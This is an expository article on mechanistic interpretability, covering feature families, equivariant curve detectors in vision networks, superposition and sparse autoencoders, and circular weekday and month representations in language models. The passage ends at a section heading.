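# Feature families related by structured transformations in language models

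## Features, transformations and families

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents internally, such as a sentence being in French or a word naming a day of the week. A feature family is a set of features that a simple rule turns into one another. The subject is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, and it has grown with the study of language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have found weekdays and months arranged in circles inside these models, numbers encoded as waves, and single concepts that recur across many languages. When a rule like this exists, one description covers many features, which changes how much there is to understand in a model and what interpretability tools should look for.

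### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, and thousands in larger models. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running sum of activations called the residual stream.

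The linear representation hypothesis is the standard account of how these vectors represent features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave it its usual form, in which each feature i has a direction Wᵢ and the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i. The features can be complicated functions of the text, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear. Much of the early evidence came from word embeddings, which are vectors for single words, where king minus man plus woman is close to queen. Another argument for the hypothesis is that most of what a network computes is linear, so a later layer can pick out a feature stored this way in a single step.

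A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, and a model of human text presumably needs far more features than that. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal, and the number of those grows exponentially with n. This causes interference, because each active feature also registers weakly as many others. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that any one text contains few of them. One of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks had two dimensions for five features. When the features were frequent, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, have since proved that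 roughly k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features and read each one back with a linear function, if at most k are active at once.

We should expect unrelated features to be nearly orthogonal, but related features behave differently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which words occur together in Wikipedia text. The overlap between feature directions was often useful. For example, the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle.

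Superposition also means that individual neurons seldom correspond to individual features, so researchers need a tool to pull the features apart. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are directions from a large learned dictionary, and the fᵢ(x) are their strengths. Training pushes the strengths towards zero so that only a few are active at a time. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. A latent is a candidate feature and need not match one feature of the model. For instance, an SAE can cover a single curved feature with many latents. Because an SAE has exactly one direction per latent, the assumption that features are single directions is built into its design.

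### Rotated curve detectors

The idea of a feature family comes from research on vision. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in a middle layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Each neuron responds to curves of a different orientation, though nobody had trained the network to detect curves. To test whether the ten were rotated copies of one detector, the researchers took images that excited one neuron and rotated them. As an image turned, that neuron's response fell along a bell-shaped curve while the next neuron's rose, and between them the neurons covered the orientations. Because photographs contain much besides curves, the researchers also drew artificial curves that varied only in orientation and radius. The best of these drawings raised a neuron's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average.

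Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, showed that this was a general pattern. InceptionV1 also has rotated copies of edge and line detectors, circle detectors at many sizes, colour detectors that differ only in hue and, deeper in the network, mirror-image pairs of dog snouts. They described it with a term from mathematics, equivariance: changing the input in a certain way changes the representation in a corresponding, predictable way. In symbols,

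f(g·x) = g·f(x).

For the curve detectors, x is a patch of image, f(x) is the list of ten neuron activations, and g is a rotation. On the left-hand side, g rotates the image, and f gives the activations for the rotated image. On the right-hand side, f gives the activations for the original image, and g reorders the list so that each value moves to the neuron for the rotated orientation. Equivariance holds if the two lists are the same.

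The rotations form a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. With ten evenly spaced orientations, each step is 36° and ten steps return to the start. Mathematicians call this group Z₁₀. Line detectors repeat after only 180°, because a line turned upside down is the same line. A circle detector's response does not change when the image turns, a special case called invariance.

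The weights between neurons have the same symmetry as the neurons' responses. Olah and colleagues found that, approximately, W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)), where W(a→b) is the weight of the connection from neuron a in one layer to neuron b in a later one, and T is the transformation that carries each neuron to its rotated counterpart. The weight therefore depends only on the relation between the two neurons. A curve detector is excited by earlier curve detectors of the same orientation and inhibited by those of the opposite orientation, and rotating this pattern of connections gives the pattern for every other member of the family. Someone who understands one member therefore understands most of how all ten work. *Curve Circuits (2021)* describes a network written by hand using principles learned from the weights, whose artificial curve neurons responded much like the natural ones across orientations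 and radii.

The match is never perfect. Some families have missing members, and the curve detectors leave two wide gaps in the orientations they cover. Superposition partly explains this. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found latents for curves at several of the missing orientations, so the family is more complete than it appeared from the neurons alone.

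Transformers can learn equivariance too, although they are not convolutional networks like InceptionV1. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports mostly low equivariance error in transformers trained on transformed copies of three-dimensional shapes, without any symmetry in the architecture. The training data for those models showed the symmetry directly. A sentence cannot be rotated by 36°, so in language the change to the input has to be something less clean, like replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday".

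### Permutations, rotations and offsets

The transformation on the activation side can take several forms, and they suit different parts of a network.

In InceptionV1, the transformation is a permutation of units: activity moves from one neuron to another. This makes sense only where individual neurons are meaningful. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, which arises when the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. The residual stream of a transformer has no such basis. Multiplying every vector in an embedding by an invertible matrix, then undoing the multiplication in the weights that follow, gives a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. Searching the residual stream for coordinates that swap places is therefore unlikely to succeed, so researchers look for relations between directions instead.

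One such relation is rotation within a subspace. The model represents a concept in one or a few planes, and the transformation rotates the activation's component in each plane by a fixed angle, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

Another transformation is a constant offset, where adding the same vector v moves any member of the family to its partner. If one vector takes king to queen, it should also take man to woman. How often this works depends heavily on which analogies are tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test this way, but fewer than 30% in a larger test with more kinds of relation.

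A rotation can take each day of the week to the next, including Sunday to Monday, but a constant offset cannot, because adding a nonzero vector v seven times moves the starting point by 7v instead of returning to it. Permutations are more closely related to rotations. In suitable coordinates, shifting ten neurons one place around a cycle rotates four separate planes by 36°, 72°, 108° and 144°, leaves one other direction unchanged, and flips the sign of another. The same algebra describes the curve detectors and a circle of weekdays.

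### A week on a circle

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as directions in a plane, each rotated 360°/7, or about 51.4°, from the previous one. If Monday is at (1, 0), repeating this rotation gives the other six days.

| Day | Angle | Coordinates | Cosine similarity with Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) | −0.22 |
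| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.90 |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.90 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.22 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.62 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. The rule "one day later" sends a vector (a, b) to (0.62a − 0.78b, 0.78a + 0.62b). It turns the vector for Tuesday into the vector for Wednesday, up to rounding. "Three days later" applies the rule three times, a turn of 154.3°, and applying it seven times returns the original vector. This is equivariance again, with g now standing for "move the day on by one", because changing the word in the text and turning the vector in the plane give the same result.

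A constant offset can't map each day to the next, because the step from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78) and the step from Tuesday to Wednesday is about (−0.85, 0.19). Neighbouring days also overlap far more than unrelated features in superposition should. Their similarity is 0.62, so a detector that measures how far an activation points towards Tuesday will respond to Monday at 62% of full strength. This response reflects how close the days are, though someone who treated the seven days as separate features would attribute it to interference. Real models also contain weekday circles, but they are less tidy. Lee and colleagues list them for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023.

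### When a family claim is empty

Some linear map permutes the features in any linearly independent set, so the existence of such a map is not evidence that the features are related. For example, the vectors for seven unrelated words, such as umbrella, Norway, divorce, copper, jazz, elbow and soup, will almost certainly be linearly independent in a space of 768 dimensions, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. There is therefore a linear map M that sends umbrella to Norway, Norway to divorce and so on, with soup going back to umbrella. M even has the right group structure, since applying it seven times returns every word to itself. If the vectors happen to be equally long and at right angles, M can be a rotation.

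The same freedom can make a plot misleading. For any chosen order, some projection onto a plane will place those seven independent vectors at the corners of a regular heptagon. A circle is therefore weak evidence of circular structure if it appears only after someone fits a projection to produce it.

The weekday circle differs because it has so few dimensions. A linear map of the plane has four free numbers, and sending Monday to Tuesday and Tuesday to Wednesday fixes all four. The map then predicts the positions of Thursday through Sunday and the return to Monday, and any of these predictions could fail. A claim that features form a family therefore has content when the rule is low-dimensional compared with the list it replaces, or when it predicts members that were not used to fit it.

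Even a low-dimensional rule can make features look related when they are not. In Elhage and colleagues' toy network, five unrelated features form a pentagon, which maps onto itself when rotated by 72°. The two-sided formula f(g·x) = g·f(x) guards against this error by requiring the rotation in activation space to match a change in the input that someone can specify and carry out.

The vision families do well by this standard. The rotation rule implied that there should be curve detectors at orientations no neuron covered, and Gorton found latents at those orientations. Olah and colleagues also trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. They predicted that it would learn the families they had seen form naturally. It classified images very poorly, but it did learn detectors for curves, boundaries and the direction of fur.

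In a study of colour in vision networks, *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) found that a random rotation, fitted to nothing, could score higher than a correctly fitted operator on a geometric measure of agreement with a true change of hue, while wrecking the computation downstream. A geometric score alone is therefore poor evidence that a model can use a transformation. Sun also rendered objects in steadily changing hues and found that 84–88% of the resulting variation in the activations lay in the first two harmonics, the components that go round once or twice as the hue goes round once. Sun then fixed the rotations in advance, rather than fitting them, and used them to read the hue of shapes the system had never seen, with a median error of 3.4°. This is a real prediction, but it does not show that training created the structure. Much of the structure came from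 the images and the architecture, and it was stronger in an untrained network than in a trained one.

### One-dimensional or linear

The circular arrangement of weekdays seems to conflict with the hypothesis that features are directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of this hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. They count the circles as counterexamples to the strong form. They add that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a feature that isn't a direction was not one of the "some".

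Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, took a different view in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the original definition had conflated two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional, each with a single direction and a single number for its strength. The other is that features behave linearly, by which he meant two properties. Composition as addition means that when two features are present together, their vectors add. Intensity as scaling means that a stronger presence of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Olah reserves the word "linear" for this behaviour and thinks it matters much more than dimension, because most existing methods would need only modest changes if features turned out to be multi-dimensional, whereas basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights, would reopen if features did not add and scale.

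The toy week shows that a feature can be linear without being one-dimensional. Doubling Tuesday's vector gives (1.25, 1.56), which still represents Tuesday, only more strongly. Since length encodes intensity, the angle must encode which day it is. Each day is a ray from the origin, and along that ray it behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. Years of success with probes (simple functions that read a property off an activation) and steering (adding a vector to change what a model writes) therefore support linear behaviour, but don't settle how many dimensions a feature has. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) reaches the same view more formally, arguing that an invertible linear map preserves planes as well as lines, so linearity doesn't single out one-dimensional features.

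In some representations, scaling a vector up changes what it means instead of making it stronger. Lee and colleagues cite work on GRUs, an older kind of network for sequences, that stored a token's position in concentric layers. If distance from the centre carries the position, a scaled-up vector represents a different position.

A day's vector can be added to the vectors of other features as long as the plane containing the days is nearly orthogonal to those features' directions. Adding two days within the plane causes confusion because the sum can look like a third day. Monday plus Wednesday is (0.78, 0.97), which points in exactly the same direction as Tuesday and is about 25% longer than Tuesday's vector. A circle therefore suits mutually exclusive values such as days, since a single token usually names only one, but it would be a bad way to store features that often occur together.

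Olah left open what distinguishes a multi-dimensional feature from a set of one-dimensional features that happen to occur together. He suggested looking for continuity. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, near (0.22, 0.97) in the toy week, that would favour a single continuous feature. He offered all of this tentatively and expected the definitions to change.

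## Days and months arranged in a circle

Trained language models contain circles much like the toy week. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports circles of weekdays, months and twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small, and circles of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. When the researchers moved a model's activation to a different point on the circle while it was answering a calendar question, its answer changed to match. Earlier work had found circles in small networks trained only on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like a clock face) and in the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark a token's position. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had previously found a language model that used a circle to represent a concept from text.

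Olah drew his distinction between linear and one-dimensional features in response to this work. Engels, Michaud and colleagues accepted it and changed the title of the 2025 conference version to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

### When a feature needs two dimensions

Any two ordinary features span a plane, so a plane that holds information about weekdays could be two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues needed a definition that rules this out. They define a feature as a function f that maps the inputs on which the feature is active to points in a space of one or more dimensions. Applying f to a large body of text produces a cloud of points. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the cloud splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of two conditions.

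One condition is that a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). A feature that meets this condition is separable. The researchers' example is the latitude and longitude of place names. A model might store both in one plane, and both would be active whenever the text named a place. But if knowing the latitude doesn't help us predict the longitude, we lose nothing by treating them as two features.

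The other condition is that the cloud is a mixture of two parts that never occur together, one of which needs fewer dimensions:

p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b).

Here w is the share of the points in the simpler part, and δ(b) means that b is exactly zero there. The example is dog breed, with a separate direction for each breed. Tokens for "poodle" lie on one axis and tokens for "beagle" on another, so the feature splits into one single-direction feature per breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

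A continuous circle is irreducible. Knowing one coordinate of a point on the circle leaves at most two possible values for the other, however we rotate the axes, so the coordinates are never independent. A straight line also meets a circle in at most two places, so no line contains a noticeable share of the data points.

Weekdays are a harder case because there are only seven of them. In the toy week, a line through Tuesday and Sunday contains two-sevenths of the points. Under the strict definition, the toy week is therefore a mixture, as is any finite set of points. Real activations are also noisy, so they rarely meet either condition exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how close a cloud of activations comes to meeting each condition.

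The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. For a cloud in a plane, the researchers try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and keep the lowest value. A score near zero means that the feature is close to separable.

The mixture index is the largest share of the cloud that fits into a thin band around a straight line:

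M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]).

The maximum is over the direction v and offset c that define the line. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. A high score means a large part of the cloud could be a simpler feature.

An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The weekday cluster in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits for separability and 0.475 for mixture. A perfect heptagon with seven equally common days would score 1.95 bits and 0.29. An artificial cloud designed to be irreducible scored 2.68 bits and 0.18, and an artificial mixture scored 0.37 bits and 0.64. The real weekdays fall between these two artificial datasets, and nearly half of their points fit inside one thin band. The case for calling them irreducible rests on their scoring better than typical clusters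 from the same model.

The researchers also considered calling a representation reducible if someone can split it without changing the model's accuracy on a task. They chose the statistical definition because the alternative requires a particular set of prompts, which prevents an open-ended search.

Engels and colleagues then used their definition of irreducible features to restate the superposition hypothesis. In their version, an activation is a sum of many sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features, each in its own subspace, and the subspaces are nearly orthogonal. Planes take up more dimensions than lines, so they expected models to use planes only for concepts that require them.

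### Searching for circles

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a single direction, so the search for circles depends on how an SAE combines latents to reconstruct one. Engels and colleagues tested this by training tiny SAEs on points from a circle. With two latents, the SAE needed both for every point, along with a constant vector to centre the reconstructed circle on the origin. With ten latents, it spread them around the circle and used only some of them for each point, which reduced the sparsity penalty from 1.93 to about 1.27. The latents could settle at any angles, since no position on a circle is special, but they lie close together, so a circle should appear in the dictionary as a group of latents with similar directions.

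The search has four steps:

1. **Cluster the dictionary directions by cosine similarity.** For GPT-2 small, the researchers took an existing SAE with about 25,000 latents, trained on layer 7, and divided it into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, a standard way to group items by their pairwise similarity. Mistral's SAE had 65,536 latents, too many for this method. There they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster, which gave about 2,700.
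2. **Rebuild the activations from one cluster.** They ran the SAE on text, set every latent outside the cluster to zero, and ignored tokens on which no latent in the cluster was active.
3. **Inspect the principal components.** These are the directions along which the rebuilt activations vary most. The researchers plotted them in pairs and looked for shapes.
4. **Score the planes.** For GPT-2, they computed both indices for components 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 4 and 5, and averaged the results for each cluster.

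They inspected about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters by eye. The three most interesting were circles of the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. In Mistral, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found the weekdays and months again. They had first tested the method on artificial data with two circles in separate planes, and it recovered both almost exactly.

The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, which corresponds to the radius of the circle, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. This fits Olah's account of a linear multi-dimensional feature.

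Principal components also give some protection against the misleading circles that a fitted projection can produce, because they depend only on how the activations vary and not on labels. The researchers chose the plane that showed each circle most clearly, but they had only a few planes to choose from. Seven items can go around a circle in 360 orders, counting mirror images as the same, and twelve items in about 20 million, so the months are very unlikely to fall in the correct order by chance.

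Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* identifies this order as the interesting part of the result. Superposition is consistent with weekdays having similar directions, and perhaps with their sharing a subspace, but it doesn't explain why they are in calendar order. Prieto and colleagues obtained a circle of months from word co-occurrence alone, which suggests that co-occurrence may explain the order.

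Mistral's circles also contained words other than the names of days and months. Tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for "winter" fell between December and January. These positions match the calendar, which is some evidence that the family extends beyond those names. It is less clear that every point on the circle is meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the activation slightly towards the previous day, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states.

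The researchers had found the three GPT-2 circles by eye, so the scores served as a check on their judgement. They ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), which increases with the separability index S and decreases with the mixture index M. The weekdays came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. With another formula for combining the indices, they came 8th, 105th and 12th, so the months' rank depends heavily on the formula. Someone who inspected only the top 30 clusters in the first ranking would have found all three circles, but would also have had to interpret 27 others. Clusters for "such" and "B" were among the highest-ranked, and neither has an obvious structure like the calendar's.

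Others have since found the weekday circle in more models. For example, *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026) reports it in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google.

### Calendar arithmetic

A circle is a natural way to do calendar arithmetic, since "two days later" is a fixed rotation. Engels and colleagues wrote two sets of prompts that might lead a model to use a circle. The first used prompts like "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven starting days and durations of one to seven days. The second asked about months in the same way, with durations of one to twelve months. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others.

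| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than chance on either task, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it. The two larger models can do the calendar tasks but fail at the same sums in abstract form, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

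The researchers also list every wrong answer from the larger models. Of Mistral's mistakes, 13 of the 18 wrong weekdays were one day early, and 17 of the 19 wrong months were one month early. An angle that fell slightly short would produce this pattern, but so would counting the starting day as day one. Mistral also got all seven questions of the form "Seven days from Monday is" wrong. This fits poorly with the idea that it rotates around the circle, because seven steps are a full turn and should lead back to the starting day.

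By contrast, all 20 of Llama's wrong answers to the weekday questions were Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, even for a question as easy as which day comes after Thursday. Llama may have defaulted to these days when its calculation failed.

### Changing the angle

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues adapted patching, which replaces part of an activation with the same part from another input. Their version sets the position on the circle directly and replaces the rest of the activation with its average across inputs.

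They began by training a circular probe on the activations at the starting day's token. They reduced each activation x to its top five principal components, written Wx, and fitted a linear map P from those five numbers to a point on the unit circle:

P = argmin Σ ‖PWx − circle(α)‖².

Here α numbers the days from 0 to 6, and circle(α) = (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). For months, 12 replaces 7. P contains ten adjustable numbers, and the seven days have only 14 coordinates to match, so a good fit for weekdays would by itself be weak evidence of a circle. Plots made without the probe are better evidence. At many layers, the circle appears in the two components with the most variation.

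Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and we want the model to continue as if the day were Thursday. The intervention replaces the activation at "Monday" with

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(Thursday) − PWx̄).

In this formula, x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which turns a point on the circle back into five principal components. The new activation is the average one, moved just far enough that the probe gives Thursday. The intervention uses only the label "Thursday", not an activation from a prompt about Thursday. It also removes any other trace of Monday from that token, which matters because models sometimes have backup ways of computing an answer. The word "Two" keeps its own activation. If the model uses the circle to represent the day, it should now answer Saturday.

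The researchers measured the result by subtracting the new answer's logit from the original answer's logit, where a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token. A more negative difference means a stronger effect. They repeated this for 294 weekday substitutions and 1,584 month substitutions, at every layer of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

In the early layers, changing the angle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, especially on the weekday task. It usually had more effect than patching the top five principal components, but that comparison favours the circle because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation unchanged and may have kept traces of the original day. The effect of all these interventions dropped around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token of the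 prompt.

This experiment shows that the activation's position in one plane is enough to determine which day the model starts from. It is weaker evidence about the shape, because it moves the activation close to the new day's actual position. The same method would work for seven points in any arrangement, as long as the model could distinguish them.

To learn more about the shape, the researchers moved the activation to points where no day lies. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 21 distances from the centre, from 0 to 2, at 100 angles each, and recorded the model's top answer for durations of two to five days. They concluded that the angle encodes the starting day. A linear feature should behave this way, but so would a model that matched each angle to the nearest of seven days, so the sweep can't show that the angles between days have their own meanings.

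Engels and colleagues fitted the probe using calendar questions, but their original search used no particular task. To connect the two, they repeated the intervention in the plane their search had found in Mistral's layer 8, which they call the SAE plane. Activations from the calendar questions also formed a circle in this plane. Because the plane was already fixed, the probe had only four numbers left to fit, so the fitting was much less able to produce a circle that was not there.

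On layer 8, the SAE plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe. The order reversed when both were carried over from layer 8 to layer 6, where the SAE plane gave −2.32 and the ordinary probe gave 0.029. This is probably because the ordinary probe had fitted details of 49 similar prompts at one layer, whereas the SAE had trained on more than a billion tokens of varied text. The researchers cautiously suggest that the SAE may have found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one. This result is the most useful for the overall argument because it shows that a circle found without reference to arithmetic can control the answer to an arithmetic question.

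### A second circle for the answer

These interventions change the day that goes into the calculation but don't show how the model computes the answer from it. Engels and colleagues roughly traced those steps by patching one component at a time. MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, first act on the starting day and the duration. A few attention heads, which move information between tokens, then copy the results to the final token, where more MLPs produce the answer.

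The top principal components at the final token show no circle for the answer because information about the two inputs obscures it. The researchers removed this information by regression. They predicted each activation from the starting day and the duration, fitting a separate vector for each possible value of either input, and subtracted the prediction. At layer 25 of Mistral, the remainder formed a clear circle with the answers in calendar order.

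The circle for the answer is a small part of the activation. At layer 21, the starting day and the duration together explained 91.4% of the variation, and adding this circle raised the figure to 94.4%. Engels and colleagues suggested that the models might be using trigonometry to add two angles, as small networks trained on modular addition do, but they did not find a small set of neurons doing this. They left open how far models use multi-dimensional features for tasks like this.

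Later work is evidence against rotation, at least in a closely related model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of circle at the input word in Llama-3.1-8B, but also found that the model adds in base 10 and then converts the total to a day or month. The two studies are compatible, because one circle can supply the starting day and another can hold the answer without the model rotating one into the other.

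### Why so few circles?

The search found little else, and this is the limitation that most affects the wider theory. The researchers inspected about 2,000 Mistral clusters and found no other feature that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. In GPT-2, the only other circle they highlighted was for years. If features with several dimensions are common, a search of this size should arguably have found more.

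Engels and colleagues do not know why their search didn't find more interpretable multidimensional features. Models may have few of them, or most may need more than two dimensions, so a method that looks at one plane at a time could miss them. The clustering may also be too crude. In Mistral, a low similarity cut-off merged the weekday latents into one huge cluster and a high cut-off split them up, although they stayed together over a fairly wide range in between. Some of the high-scoring clusters may also be real families that nobody has managed to interpret.

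The last possibility deserves weight because people searched by looking at plots for shapes they already knew, and a circle of weekdays is very easy to recognise. A family with an unfamiliar rule, or one whose members have no standard order, would have been much easier to overlook. The number of circles found is therefore a poor estimate of how many families there are.

The researchers also caution that their definition is purely statistical, so a feature can count as irreducible whether or not the model uses it. The two indices measure only the degree of irreducibility, and there is no agreed threshold. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. They describe their evidence for the multi-dimensional version of superposition as preliminary and say that a different theory may describe these representations better.

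## Whether the weekday circle is continuous

Seven weekday points in a ring look the same on a plot whether the model uses a continuous circle or only those seven positions. On a continuous circle, the angle can take any value, and a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday has a meaning, such as midnight.

Whether the circle is continuous determines which transformations belong to the family. On a continuous circle, a rotation by any amount turns one meaningful activation into another. In the toy week, a turn of 25.7° would move the time forward by half a day. If the days are seven separate states, only shifts by whole days are meaningful, and these form the group Z₇. The 25.7° turn would then take Monday to a point that represents nothing. The days form a family in both cases, but steering a model along the arcs between days relies on the points there having meanings, which they would have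 only on a continuous circle.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, and assumes a continuous one-to-one map from the values to directions in activation space. The directions then have the same topology as the values, so a circle of values gives a closed loop and a set of seven values gives seven points. Whether the weekday circle is continuous therefore depends on which concept the model has learned. "Day of the week" has seven values and "time of the week" has a continuum, but both would put Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

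Drawing a smooth curve through the seven days can't establish whether the circle is continuous, because a smooth curve can be drawn through any seven points. Gupta and colleagues argue that evidence for continuity must show both that some real inputs produce activations in the arcs between the days and that those activations affect the model's behaviour in a way that fits an intermediate meaning.

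### Evidence for a continuous circle

The days in Engels and colleagues' plots sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, so the researchers looked for text that would fill the gaps. They gave Mistral 7B phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for all seven days, and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane in which the plain day names varied most. The early version of each day lay towards the previous day and the late version towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. The comparison was visual and included no control phrases unrelated to time.

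More evidence comes from steering. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is two days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for all questions with the same answer to get one centroid for each day, then fitted a smooth curve (a spline) through the seven centroids. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, treating each output as a list of probabilities for the seven days. The model usually gave most of the probability to one day and most of the remainder to its neighbours, so the outputs formed a loop in calendar order too.

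Distances along the two curves matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99. Straight-line distances between activations matched less well, at 0.89. The researchers then moved the activation from one day's centroid to another's in 50 steps. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way. When they took a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The outputs also strayed less from the curve of natural outputs when the researchers followed the curve, with an average score of 0.34 compared with 0.93 for the straight line. Months, letters and ages showed the same pattern.

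These results show that the curve is a better route for steering than a straight line, but they are weaker evidence that the arcs have meanings of their own. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the model divides its probability between the two names, as we would also expect from a blend of two separate states. The curve also describes the answer the model is about to give, only a few layers before the output, rather than the day in the question. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, describes the activations as seven clusters with a path fitted through them.

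### Steering early and late

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, but steered much earlier in the network. Their main prompts were sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." They avoided arithmetic questions because those lead the model to name a day, which could make the representation look discrete. Where they read the output, the names of the seven days had 74% of the probability in the arithmetic prompts and 2% in the main prompts.

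The researchers changed the activation at the day's token in layer 2 and measured the effect at the full stop, mostly in layer 28. The new activation was

x = a + σ(u) − c.

Here, a is the original activation, c is the centroid for the day in the prompt, and σ(u) is the point at position u on the curve. If u is the position of another day, the formula adds the difference between the two days' centroids. Values of u between the positions of adjacent days cover the arcs between their centroids.

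Equal steps around the ring had unequal effects. The output and the layer 28 activation hardly changed near each day but changed quickly in the arcs between days, so the response looked like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response, consistent with the earlier result. Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast using Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions.

Earlier work on other prompts helps explain why the layer matters. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts and moved the activation just after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's. If the prompts were dissimilar, the output barely changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then barely changed again. If they were similar, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and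 "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that each additional layer of GPT-2 Large made the flat stretches flatter and the jump sharper. The flat stretches disappeared when the researchers froze the outputs of the MLPs.

Steering at layer 28 leaves few layers in which plateaus can form, so we should expect a smooth response there even if the model treats the days as separate states. The staircase is also ambiguous, because later layers could be rounding a continuous angle to the nearest day. Even then, those layers would make little use of the angles between days.

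### Seven minima in sensitivity

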